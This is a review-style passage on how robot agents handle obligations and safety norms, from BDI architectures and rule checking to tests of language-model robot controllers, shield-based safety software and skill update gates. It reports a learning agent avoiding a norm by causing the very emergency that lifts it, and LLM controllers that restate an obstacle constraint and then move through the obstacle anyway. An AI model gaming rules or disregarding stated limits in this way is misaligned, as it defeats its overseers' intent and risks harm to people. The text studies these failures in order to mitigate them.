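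An agent can take an obligation into account at several points in this cycle, when it generates and filters its goals, when it chooses a plan, or while it carries out a plan. The designs below differ mainly in which of these points they use.

### Obligations that override desires

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to the BDI model at the stage where the agent forms its goals. A BOID agent has four sets of rules, one each for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Every rule has the form "if φ, then w". The agent starts from its observations and builds up a set of statements E, which describes what it believes and will try to bring about. It may apply a rule if

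φ ∈ E and ¬w ∉ E,

meaning that the rule's condition is in the set and its conclusion does not contradict anything there. If several rules qualify, the agent applies the one with the highest priority, adds its conclusion and starts again. It stops when no rule adds anything new. (The printed definition omits the requirement that a rule add something new. Without it, the agent would apply the first rule forever.)

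The order of the four sets settles most conflicts, because whatever enters E first blocks anything that contradicts it. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. They call an agent "social" if obligations come before desires and "selfish" if the order is reversed.

The care robot needs three rules. The first is a belief that it cannot deliver medicine and press the button at the same time. The second is an obligation to press the button if someone has fallen. The third is to deliver the medicine, which is an intention if the robot has already committed to the delivery and a desire otherwise. The rules contain no deadlines, so the 30-second limit becomes "now".

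| Order | Type | If delivery is an intention | If delivery is only a desire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIOD | Social | Keeps delivering | Raises the alarm |
| BOID | Social | Raises the alarm | Raises the alarm |
| BODI | Social | Raises the alarm | Raises the alarm |
| BIDO | Selfish | Keeps delivering | Keeps delivering |
| BDIO | Selfish | Keeps delivering | Keeps delivering |
| BDOI | Selfish | Raises the alarm | Keeps delivering |

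A "social" robot can thus ignore a fallen resident because it has already set off with the medicine. Broersen and colleagues intend this stability, because an agent that reconsidered every commitment would finish little. In their example, a man who intends to go to the cinema does so even though he is obliged to visit his mother, unless something makes him reconsider. To make a care robot help the resident, an engineer would have to choose BOID or BODI, or make a fall trigger reconsideration.

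After the alarm, the robot can resume the delivery if a rule for it is still in one of the sets, because the agent recalculates E on every cycle. The paper mentions a similar case, a man who postpones a holiday so that he can visit his mother-in-law in hospital, but leaves the scheduling of such postponed intentions to further research. *BOID**, a later design by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), continues this work on how agents adopt and prioritise future goals.

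### Removing plans and ranking plans

Normative AgentSpeak(L) applies obligations and bans to the agent's plan library. The agent creates new plans when it accepts an obligation, and suppresses every plan that contains a forbidden action when it accepts a ban (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024, *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*).

The ban on the bedroom still lets the care robot carry out the delivery and corridor-button plans. Suppose the corridor button is 50 seconds away and a button in the bedroom is only 10 seconds away. The agent has suppressed the plan for the bedroom button, so it drives to the corridor and raises the alarm 20 seconds late. It cannot decide that the fall justifies entering the bedroom. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* identifies this inability to violate a norm deliberately as a limitation. The inability also provides a kind of safety,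 because nobody has to trust the robot's judgement about when to break the rule.

Suppression can also remove too much. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of a flood-response plan that isolates an area X, evacuates everyone from X to another area Y, and sends in emergency services. If a rule forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, their design, Nu-BDI, keeps the plan and rules out only the unsafe values of Y. Similarly, a ban on one bedroom need only exclude that room from a general plan for pressing the nearest button, rather than remove the whole plan.

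Nu-BDI can still act when every available plan breaks some norm. Yan and colleagues explain that it marks each step that a norm affects, scores the plans with a utility function, and chooses the one that violates the norms least. The care robot would compare a late alarm with an intrusion into the bedroom, and its choice would depend on the value the programmer gave each.

Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that every action succeeds, because existing BDI languages have no model of how actions fail. This is a serious limitation for a robot. If its finger misses the button, a plan that looked compliant will not raise the alarm, and the ranking does not include that risk.

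### Scheduling an obligation before its deadline

N-2APL, an agent programming language that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) describe in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, handles time explicitly. It represents a conditional obligation as

⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩,

which means that if c holds, agent ι must bring about o before the deadline d or incur the sanction s. For the care robot, c is a fall, o is a raised alarm, and d is 30 seconds after the fall. The sanction might be a formal report of the failure. A program does not mind such a report, so the sanction matters only through the priority that the programmer gives to avoiding it.

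The agent adds the obligation to its goals. It then goes through its plans from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that can meet its deadline without making an already scheduled plan late. Plans can run in parallel unless they might interfere with one another, as two that drive the wheels might, in which case they have to run one at a time.

Suppose the programmer has ranked the alarm above the delivery. The scheduler works as follows:

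1. It considers the alarm first. The plan takes 20 seconds and the deadline is in 30, so it goes into the schedule.
2. It considers the delivery, which is already running and needs another 120 seconds. N-2APL does not let one driving plan interrupt another and resume it later, so the delivery would have to finish before the alarm.
3. The alarm would then go off after 140 seconds. The scheduler drops the delivery plan.

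The robot has plenty of time to deliver the medicine after the alarm, but the agent drops the plan instead of postponing it. If the robot had not yet set off, the scheduler would have placed the delivery after the alarm.

The medicine still arrives, because the published rules remove the plan but keep the goal. On a later cycle the agent can create a new delivery plan and schedule it after the alarm, but the new plan starts from its first step. If that step is to collect the medicine from the dispensary, the robot may fetch a second dose while the first is still on its tray. A programmer can prevent this by writing another plan for a robot that already has the medicine. Starting again also takes longer. Suppose the whole delivery takes 180 seconds and the medicine is due in 150. If the detour adds no travel time, resuming the old plan would take 140 seconds, with 20 for the alarm and 120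 for the rest of the delivery, and would meet the deadline. Starting again would take 200 seconds and miss it.

When the corridor button is 50 seconds away and the bedroom button is 10 seconds away, N-2APL compares the priority of the alarm with that of the ban on entering the bedroom. If the alarm ranks at least as high, the robot goes into the bedroom. If the ban ranks higher, the robot raises no alarm, because the bedroom plan is forbidden and the corridor plan would miss its deadline. The simpler agent that suppresses plans would still have pressed the corridor button, but late.

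### When two obligations conflict

Suppose two residents fall at the same time in different wings, each with its own alarm button. The robot can reach either button in 20 seconds but needs another 40 to drive between them, so it cannot meet both deadlines.

N-2APL keeps the obligation with the worse sanction, or whichever it processes first if the sanctions are equal. It permanently drops the plan for the other obligation, because the agent will incur that sanction anyway and, according to Alechina and colleagues, gains nothing by continuing. The second resident therefore gets no alarm, although an alarm after 60 seconds would be far better than none. The methods that relax numerical requirements would treat the 30-second limit as adjustable. In N-2APL, the programmer could add a lower-priority obligation, for example to raise the alarm within five minutes.

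Yan and colleagues propose a language, NPL(s), in which missing a deadline can trigger further rules. In their example, Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and Bob has two seconds to collect it. A care home could use the same mechanism to pass a missed alarm to a second robot. An obligation in NPL(s) can also lapse when a stated condition stops being true, so the robot could resume its delivery if the resident got up unhurt.

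A BOID agent can work out the consequences of each choice before it commits to one. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he decides to break his promise to him. The duty to tell Bob does not exist until Al makes that decision, but it should influence the decision. The agent therefore builds a complete set of statements for each option, including any further duties, and then selects one set. The researchers list six ways to select, including at random, and say that all have drawbacks.

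N-2APL uses a fixed ranking in which one goal is more important than any number of lower-ranked goals. This makes the choice quick to calculate, with scheduling time growing with the square of the number of plans. Finding the schedule with the greatest total value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, if one task excludes two others of equal priority, an N-2APL agent may choose the one task and leave the two undone.

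The kind of ranking the programmer writes also matters. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses numbers that can be added and subtracted. The agent in the paper plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop distributing water for a while, and breaking this rule carries a penalty of 10.

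Suppose stopping the water would make the hospital impossible to run. A plan that obeys the rule would score 18, for the camp alone, while a plan that breaks it would score 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. The agent would therefore keep distributing water in which it had detected poison. Shams and colleagues designed the method to allow violations when an important goal is at stake, and their software is provably correct in the sense that it finds the highest-scoring plans. The problem would be the penalty of 10, which is too low for this case. With a penalty above 25, the agent would stop the water.

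### Proving that the agent chooses the lesser violation

Once someone has ranked principles by how serious it is to violate them, engineers can check that an agent follows the ranking. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) did this for Ethan, a BDI agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the agent assumes its plans are acceptable in ordinary flight. In an emergency, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, for example by risking a certain kind of collision or breaking a rule of the air. The agent then picks the plan whose violations rank as least serious.

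The researchers used AJPF, the model checker that also checked the rover's agent, to prove that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available plans are worse. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that AJPF follows every possible path through the program. For the aircraft, this included every combination of plans that the planner might offer. Five kinds of landing site, each available or not, would give 32 combinations.

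*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports a more specific check that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. This check complements the general proof because it can catch mistakes in the ranking. If someone had ranked landing in a field as worse than landing on a road, an agent that followed the ranking would still satisfy the general property, but it would fail this check.

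Such proofs are possible because the agent chooses according to explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends using a BDI agent, or something similar, to make a robot's high-level decisions. A language model given a constraint in words has no comparable set of rules to check.

The proof assumes that the planner's labels are correct. If the planner labels a busy road as an empty field, the agent will land on the road and still satisfy every property. The proof also covers only the situations the researchers included. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that model checkers could not handle dynamic change in real time, so a robot could not simply repeat the proof in flight when its circumstances changed.

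### Finding contradictions in the rules

Several research groups write robots' obligations as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. These rules state how a robot should respond to particular events, not what its overall goals are. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a healthcare robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway.

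Some earlier work translated "unless" into logic as "or", which is ambiguous when a rule has two exceptions. Suppose a robot should open the curtains (p), with exceptions for when the user is undressed (q) and when the user is highly distressed (r). The rule could become p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. If the user is undressed but calm and the robot leaves the curtains closed, as it should, the first formula is true and the second is false, so a checker using the second would report a violation. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* avoids this by treating the rule as a chain in which each exception replaces the response before it.

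Exceptions can also take effect while the robot is acting. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes clauses that cancel the original response and oblige the robot to carry out another.

A long list of such rules can contain contradictions that its writers miss. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks for five problems. The examples here extend the care robot's rules.

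| Problem | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuous conflict | The robot can never follow a rule once it applies | "If someone falls in the bedroom, go to them", with a ban on entering the bedroom |
| Situational conflict | The rules contradict one another in some situations | The alarm rule and the bedroom ban, when only the bedroom button is near enough |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people wanted to prevent | The robot may leave a fallen resident alone after the alarm |
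| Excessive restriction | The rules prevent the robot from doing its job | The medicine has to go to the bedroom |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | "Raise the alarm within 60 seconds", when another rule says 30 |

The tool translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether certain behaviour is possible. To test whether the 60-second rule is redundant, for example, it searches for a case in which the robot breaks that rule but obeys all the others. No such case exists, because a robot that raises the alarm within 30 seconds has also raised it within 60, so the rule is redundant. To check for conflicts, the tool searches for behaviour that obeys all the rules in a given situation. If there is none, it reports the rules responsible.

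Other tools compare rules in pairs. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) mentions SLEECVAL, which translates rules into a notation for timed processes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this approach finds problems between two rules as the agent carries them out over time, while LEGOS examines the whole set at once. The paper recommends using both and applies them to the rules of an assistive robot called ALMI.

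The care robot shows why the rules need to be checked together. Suppose there are only two buttons, one in the bedroom and one in the corridor, and a new rule bans the robot from the corridor while the floor is wet. The robot can obey any two of the three rules, but not all three if a resident falls while the floor is wet. The proof by Fantechi and colleagues that checking features in pairs is enough does not cover this case, because their features carry out fixed actions, whereas the alarm rule requires a result the robot can achieve in more than one way.

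The tools depend on people to state the purpose of the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC can report that the rules are insufficient only if someone has stated what they should prevent, and it can report a conflict about the buttons only if the rules include the buttons' location. Its user evaluation was a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, which is enough to find awkward features in the software but not to show that it helps people write better rules.

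### False beliefs and physical robots

Every design described so far acts on the agent's beliefs. If the fall detector misses a fall, the obligation never arises, and even an agent that ranks obligations above everything else will still deliver the medicine. BOID is particularly vulnerable to false alarms because it can override its other beliefs but not its observations. A faulty sensor that keeps reporting falls could stop the robot from ever completing a delivery. Proving that the agent chooses correctly among its options does not protect against sensor errors, so engineers have to test the sensors separately.

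Plan durations are also harder to predict on a physical robot. N-2APL assumes that each plan has a fixed, known duration. But a robot that reaches the corridor button in 20 seconds when the corridor is empty may take 35 when a wheelchair is in the way, and miss its deadline. The scheduler would also underestimate the time needed for the two falls. It would add two 20-second plans and get 40 seconds, but the robot would need 60 because it starts the second drive from a different place. With a 45-second deadline, the agent would commit to a schedule it could not keep.

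Most of the evidence comes from software agents. Broersen and colleagues tested BOID on short examples in a Prolog program, such as an agent that books a cheap hotel if it is social and a better one if it is selfish. Alechina and colleagues support N-2APL with theorems, and Nu-BDI's main example is a team of software assistants that advise people during a flood. These are good tests of the reasoning, but a robot must also stop its current task safely, perhaps with medicine on its tray or a person leaning on its arm, before it can act on its obligation.

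### Teaching a robot to follow norms

Writing a rule for every situation is impractical in a large, unpredictable environment. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, handles such environments better but doesn't guarantee what the program will learn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines rules with reinforcement learning in a system called π-NoCCHIO. The learning agent, like Pinocchio, will do anything for a reward, and a program that reasons about norms supervises it, like Jiminy Cricket.

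The supervisor represents several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. Each can contribute arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, the bedroom ban applies by default. The argument "a resident has fallen in there" defeats it, and the argument "a nurse is already with them" defeats that argument, so the ban applies again. The supervisor determines which arguments remain undefeated and reports any violation to the agent during training.

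Alcaraz builds on an earlier system, AJAR, which combined the supervisor's judgement and the task reward into a single number, so a large enough reward could outweigh a violation, as it did for the poisoned water. Another predecessor, NGRL, gives priority to compliance. π-NoCCHIO selects actions in a related way, called δ-lexicographic selection. Ordinary lexicographic selection compares actions by their expected violations first and uses the reward only to break ties. The δ is presumably a tolerance, which would help because learned estimates are rarely exactly equal.

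Alcaraz tested the agent in four versions of a simulated taxi world, with norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping on the road. The experiments tracked reward and violations during training and compared ordinary and δ-lexicographic selection. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts the supervisor's arguments from data, so that experts do not have to write them all by hand, and compares its accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets. The taxi world is very different from a care home, and Alcaraz lists complex environments and formal guarantees as future work.

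Alcaraz's thesis also identifies the problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent escapes a norm by causing an exception to it. For example, if a care robot may enter the bedroom only in an emergency, but its shortest delivery route runs through the bedroom, it could learn to cause an emergency without ever breaking the rule as written. Penalising every agent that triggers an exception would be unfair to those with a legitimate reason. Alcaraz therefore tests countermeasures in scenarios that vary whether the agent or something else causes the exception, whether the agent could reach its goal without it, and whether another of the agent's goals makes the exception unavoidable.

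## A language-model robot whose stored skills ignore safety constraints

Some newer robots choose their actions with a language model instead of a BDI agent's explicit rules. The model writes the robot's commands and is told in its prompt what the robot must not do. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a robot obeys an instruction not to touch an obstacle. When the robot had stored skills to draw on, it moved the obstacle in more than half of its runs.

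### How the robot stores a skill

The robot's controller is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code, then writes more based on the result. Its commands can move the gripper to a position, turn the wrist, open or close the gripper, or call a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network trained on robot demonstrations to convert camera images and a short instruction directly into movements. The agent calls the VLA for delicate work, such as grasping an oddly shaped object.

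This design comes from *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agent first practises a task in one reference scene, which it can reset after a failure. When it succeeds, it saves the sequence of commands as a skill. One such skill calls the VLA with the instruction "grasp the black bowl", moves the gripper to a given position, and releases the bowl. In a new scene, the agent follows the same sequence but measures the positions again.

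Stored skills help a lot when objects have moved. On one set of tasks with swapped object positions, Zhang and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 87% of the time with its memory and 31% without it.

The saved sequence for the bowl has no entry for obstacles. It works only if the space around the bowl is clear, but unlike a contract, it does not include this assumption, so the agent has nothing to check before reusing it.

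### The obstacle tests

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It adds a household object that the robot must not disturb, such as a wine bottle or a mug, to each of 16 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has two versions. At Level I, the obstacle stands next to the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II, it stands further away, on the natural path to the destination.

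Xu and colleagues ran each version from ten starting layouts, which gives 160 runs per level. They measured three percentages:

- Task success counts runs in which the robot completes the task, even if it hits the obstacle.
- Collision avoidance counts runs in which the obstacle never moves more than 1 mm, even if the robot fails the task.
- Safe success counts runs that meet both conditions.

A robot that never moved would score 100% for collision avoidance, so safe success is the most informative of the three.

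The researchers compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, in three settings. In the "alone" setting, the language model controls the arm without stored skills or a VLA. The "with skills" setting adds both, and the third setting also adds SafeHarness, the researchers' safety software.

| Model and setting | Level I: task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success | Level II: task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success |
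| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 43.1% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 19.4% | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 44.4% | 18.1% | 13.1% | 68.1% | 69.4% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with SafeHarness | 86.2% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 71.2% | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Astra alone | 36.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 74.4% | 31.3% |
| Astra with skills | 56.9% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 43.1% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Astra with SafeHarness | 90.0% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 72.5% | 91.2% | 72.5% |

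At Level I, skills made both models much less safe. Astra completed 59 of its 160 runs without skills and 91 with them, but the number it completed safely fell from 49 to 19. Skills may have led to extra collisions by getting the robot as far as the obstacle more often, but that would not explain the loss of 30 safe runs.

At Level II, skills raised GPT-5.5's scores on all three measures, whereas Astra with skills completed more tasks but had fewer safe successes.

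### Why the agent broke a rule it had restated

The agent had detected the obstacles. In one run, it had to put orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. It mentioned the bottle in its written reasoning but then moved the gripper in a straight line through the bottle.

Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to the stored skills, which the agent had acquired in scenes without obstacles. When a skill matches the task, the agent replays it instead of adapting it to the constraint. Skills seldom cover carrying an object across the table, so the agent has to plan that part from scratch, and the researchers believe it considers the constraint mainly then. This would explain why GPT-5.5 with skills did badly when the obstacle was beside the target and much better when the obstacle was on the path.

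This explanation fits Astra less well. Astra's collision avoidance at Level II fell from 74.4% to 49.4% when it used stored skills, even though carrying the object should have made it plan from scratch there too.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the stored skills from that of the VLA, because the researchers added both at once. The VLA may cause many of the collisions. When Hu and colleagues let a VLA called π0.5 control the arm alone, it avoided the obstacle in only 17.1% of runs, close to the 18.1% and 19.4% that the agents with skills scored at Level I. Testing an agent with stored skills but no VLA would help show which one needs fixing.

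Xu and colleagues suggest that the length of the conversation also contributes. The constraint appears near the beginning, and each later command and camera image adds to the text until the model has to process tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text). They cite studies in which language models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. Their comparison doesn't test this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by repeating the constraint before every movement and counting the collisions again.

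### What the Astra result shows about stronger models

Across both levels combined, Astra with skills was the least safe of the six settings, with 34.4% collision avoidance and 18.8% safe success. GPT-5.5 with skills scored 43.8% and 31.3%. The researchers conclude that a stronger language model does not solve the problem, and the result supports this for these two models and this set of skills.

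This result does not show that stronger models are less safe in general. Without skills, Astra was safer than GPT-5.5, and with SafeHarness it had the best scores of all. With skills, Astra avoided the obstacle in 31 runs at Level I, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Its low overall score with skills comes from Level II, where it also completed far fewer tasks than GPT-5.5, so the newer model was not the more capable one in this setting.

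A better coding model may still make the VLA's tendency to hit obstacles matter more. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that stronger coding models produced larger gains in task success, and that the agents' code handed familiar tasks directly to the VLA. This is a sensible way to finish a task, but on a cluttered table it gives control to a module that hits most obstacles. The study measured task success, not collisions, so it doesn't show how often this leads to collisions.

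### SafeHarness step by step

SafeHarness moves the constraint out of the conversation and into a program that checks each movement. It divides the task into phases that end when the gripper picks something up or puts it down. For the orange juice, one phase ends at the carton and the next at the basket. In each phase, the system works as follows:

1. An image-segmentation model finds the target and the obstacle and draws a box around each.
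2. The language model proposes a route as a series of points that ends at the target and stays out of the obstacle's box.
3. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it is holding, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The language model then proposes another route.
4. The arm follows an accepted route, and the program checks each stretch again before the arm moves. If the gripper comes closer to the obstacle than planned, or gets stuck more than 3 cm short of a point, the arm stops and the language model plans again from there.
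5. Before the gripper descends, the program checks whether it would come within 2 cm of the obstacle. If so, the gripper approaches from the side furthest from the obstacle. If no side is clear, it turns so that its fingers open alongside the obstacle, and it lowers any object it is carrying straight down.
6. The agent calls the VLA only once the gripper is within 3 cm of the target.

The system plans again for each phase because a gripper holding a carton needs more room than an empty one.

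To measure what each part contributes, Xu and colleagues ran the agent with only the route planning (steps 1 to 4) and with only the contact rules (step 5). The table gives safe success over both levels.

| Setting | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With skills only | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| Plus contact rules | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Plus route planning | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Plus both | 73.1% | 78.1% |

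Route planning helped more than the contact rules, even at Level I, where the obstacle stands next to the target. One reason is that, after the grasp, a tall object can hit its neighbours as soon as the arm lifts it. The agent's usual grasp also happened to keep the gripper clear of many obstacles on its own.

As safety improved, task success also rose, from 50.0% to 81.2% for Astra. Collisions often make the task fail. Hu and colleagues describe robots that knocked over an obstacle, which then blocked the object they were supposed to pick up.

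### The failures that remain

In 70 of its 320 runs, Astra with SafeHarness still moved the obstacle or failed to finish the task. Judging from the percentages, it moved the obstacle in 26 of these runs, including 10 in which it completed the task. In the other 44, it left the obstacle alone but did not finish.

The researchers also tested SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a can or a bottle on a plate, with two obstacles on the table. Over 40 trials, it completed the task 65% of the time and avoided collisions 82.5% of the time. Without SafeHarness, the same agent completed the task 27.5% of the time and avoided collisions 45% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the robot still hit something in 7 of 40 trials, so it is far from ready to work in a kitchen with people.

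The simulated scores would miss some collisions because SafeLIBERO's standard score counts only those with the obstacle added to each scene. A robot could avoid the wine bottle, knock over a bowl and still count as safe. SafeHarness's route check has a similar gap because it covers the gripper and what it holds but not the rest of the arm.

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. It counted movement of any object the robot did not need to touch as a disturbance, and it introduced a shield that protects the whole arm and the object in its grip. The robot disturbed nothing in 97.38% of runs, but that includes the 38% in which it did not finish the task. It finished without disturbing anything in only 59.38%. These figures are not directly comparable with SafeHarness's, because Zhen and colleagues ignored movements of up to 1 cm and told the system which objects belonged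 to the task.

### Planning around an obstacle or correcting each command

Xu and colleagues compare SafeHarness with AEGIS, a shield that Hu and colleagues placed between a VLA and the arm. AEGIS changes each command as little as possible while ensuring that

dh/dt ≥ −10h,

where h is the distance between the gripper and the obstacle, each approximated by an ellipsoid. At 5 cm the gripper may approach at up to 50 cm per second, and at 1 cm at up to 10 cm per second. The permitted speed falls to zero before they touch.

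AEGIS can slow or deflect a bad approach but cannot choose to grasp from a different side. Its corrections can also push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, and the VLA may behave erratically in those positions. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded less often with AEGIS (46.3%) than without it (54.3%).

SafeHarness with Astra beat AEGIS by 13.7 percentage points in task success and 23.0 in collision avoidance. But the AEGIS figures match those in the original AEGIS paper, where most tasks had a limit of 300 time steps and the longest had 550. SafeHarness had up to 900 steps, and its successful runs took about 400 on average, so extra time probably accounts for part of its lead in task success. The extra time is less likely to explain the lead in collision avoidance, because a longer run gives the robot more chances to hit something.

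### Conflicts between written skills

In these tests, a skill conflicted with a constraint, but skills by different authors can also conflict with one another. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. The skills it checks are written instructions for software agents that edit spreadsheets, use websites or repair code.

SkillFusion uses a language model to break each skill into single instructions and record what kind of instruction each is and when it applies. It then compares instructions from different skills if they are of the same kind and can apply at the same time, along with some pairs that this filter might wrongly exclude. Each pair gets one of four labels:

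- In a hard conflict, the instructions require incompatible actions. SkillFusion states when each applies, or gives one priority.
- In a soft conflict, they compete without contradicting each other, as "write concise code" and "add extensive comments" do. SkillFusion looks for one instruction that satisfies both.
- Redundant instructions repeat each other, and SkillFusion keeps the more complete one.
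- Compatible instructions need no change.

For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends an add-on library for editing, while another allows only Python's standard library for auditing. A merged skill can keep both rules by stating which task each applies to.

People had labelled 60 of 300 test pairs as incompatible. SkillFusion found 50 of these and wrongly flagged nine others. Agents with its merged skills had a task completion rate 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher than agents whose skills a language model had rewritten, criticised and revised. Because SkillFusion mostly compares instructions in pairs, it could miss a conflict that arises only when three are combined, such as the one between the care robot's two banned rooms and its alarm.

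Huang and colleagues did not test SkillFusion on robots, and they state that operational safety needs separate assessment. SkillFusion would probably miss the conflict over the orange juice. "Move the carton to the basket" and "do not touch the bottle" are compatible as written and conflict only when the bottle is in the way. If a skill's description included how much clear space it needs, the software could compare that requirement with the scene, but the robot would still have to measure the scene.

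*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes a program that checks a robot's plan against the obstacles marked in the scene before the robot carries it out. The program calculates how close each skill's route comes to the nearest obstacle. It also checks ten points on the straight line from the end of one skill to the start of the next, where two skills that are safe separately could cause a collision in sequence. The tests ran the plans symbolically, without moving an arm, so they could not detect collisions caused by the gripper slipping or the vision-language-action model straying from the route.

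## Updating skill modules in service, and a shield that stopped the robot

SafeHarness checked how a robot used skills that stayed the same. A robot in long service may also retrain its skills, replacing modules that people already rely on. In 2026 Qin and colleagues, the group behind AEROS, studied a system meant to test new versions, withdraw bad ones and use a shield to block unsafe movements. They tried it in simulation on six robot-arm tasks, from picking up an object to fitting a peg into a hole with two arms. The test for new versions worked but had a drawback. The shield prevented violations mainly by stopping the robot, and the way the skills shared control undid work that the robot had already finished.

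### Judging a skill by its behaviour

When a programmer edits the cleaning robot's obstacle avoider, a colleague can compare the old and new code line by line. A learned skill cannot be checked this way because it is a policy, in this study a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. Retraining changes the network's numerical parameters without recording why. A single policy had about 107,000 parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the new version presses harder on the peg.

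Engineers therefore have to run the new version and measure what it does. The number of trials is limited, so a worse version can look better by luck. Most research on continual learning addresses how to improve a model without losing its old abilities. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) instead addresses how a robot already in service can safely adopt the improved version.

The system that Qin and colleagues studied has four parts:

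- A fixed planner decides which module runs. Training never alters it, so engineers know that only the modules have changed.
- A promotion gate tests each new version before the robot uses it.
- A rollback rule restores the previous version if performance drops in use.
- A shield checks every movement command.

Keeping the planner fixed did not measurably lower the success rate. On the two-arm peg task, a fixed and a trainable planner both reached a best success rate of 55.6%, averaged over three training runs. But the runs with the fixed planner ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, although they differed only in their random numbers, so three runs are too few to rule out a real difference.

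### The promotion gate

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on the peg task. Each training run had 13 iterations, and each iteration produced a new version of the modules. The gate ran the new and current versions for 30 episodes (attempts at the task) each, separate from training. It promoted the new version only if its average reward, a score for progress, was at least 90% of the current version's. The researchers used reward because complete successes were too rare to compare.

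In each of four runs, the researchers replaced the new version with a damaged one at iterations 5, 8 and 11 by adding random noise to every parameter. The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the damage nearly guaranteed this result. They chose enough noise to push the loss of reward well above the gate's limit, and the damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4%. Versions that lost between 5% and 15% would have been a harder test.

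The gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions that the researchers had not deliberately damaged. It rejected none in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because training can make a policy worse. The researchers did not determine how many, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Still, a gate can hold back many updates, and this one also needed 60 extra episodes per iteration.

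Even a gate that works as intended can let a skill decline. It compares each version only with the one before, so seven updates that each lost just under 10% of the reward would all pass, though together they would lose more than half of it. Also comparing each version with a fixed early one would prevent this. Thirty episodes are also too few to find rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100 episodes has a 74% chance of appearing in none of the 30.

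### Rollback after a bad update

In a second set of runs, the system put every new version into use without testing it first. It restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations. For example, after rewards of 300, 310 and 320, the median is 310, and a reward below 263.5 would trigger a rollback.

This rule caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never reacted to an undamaged one. The three it missed were all in the same run, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. The researchers later repeated the check with different amounts of noise. At less than half the original amount, the rule never triggered, because the losses stayed below 15%. At the original amount, it triggered in 11 of 12 trials. Two of the four runs had losses close to the limit, so whether the rule triggered in those runs depended on small variations in the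 reward.

The rule can also miss a slow decline, because the median falls along with the reward. If a skill lost 5% each iteration, each result would be only about 10% below the median, and the system would never restore an earlier version.

Rollback acts only after the robot has used the bad version. In a third set of runs, with neither gate nor rollback, the damaged versions reduced the reward by 14.5% on average. Further training usually restored the reward after about one iteration, but a physical robot could drop or break things in the meantime. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend using both, with the gate first.

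### The shield's keep-out box

The shield had limits for speed, force and position. One of these was a keep-out zone, a square that the gripper was not supposed to enter. The square was 10 cm wide and centered on the origin of the simulator's coordinates. The code added a safety margin of 8 cm on every side, which made the square 26 cm wide and its area almost seven times as large. The enlarged square lay across the space through which the gripper had to move.

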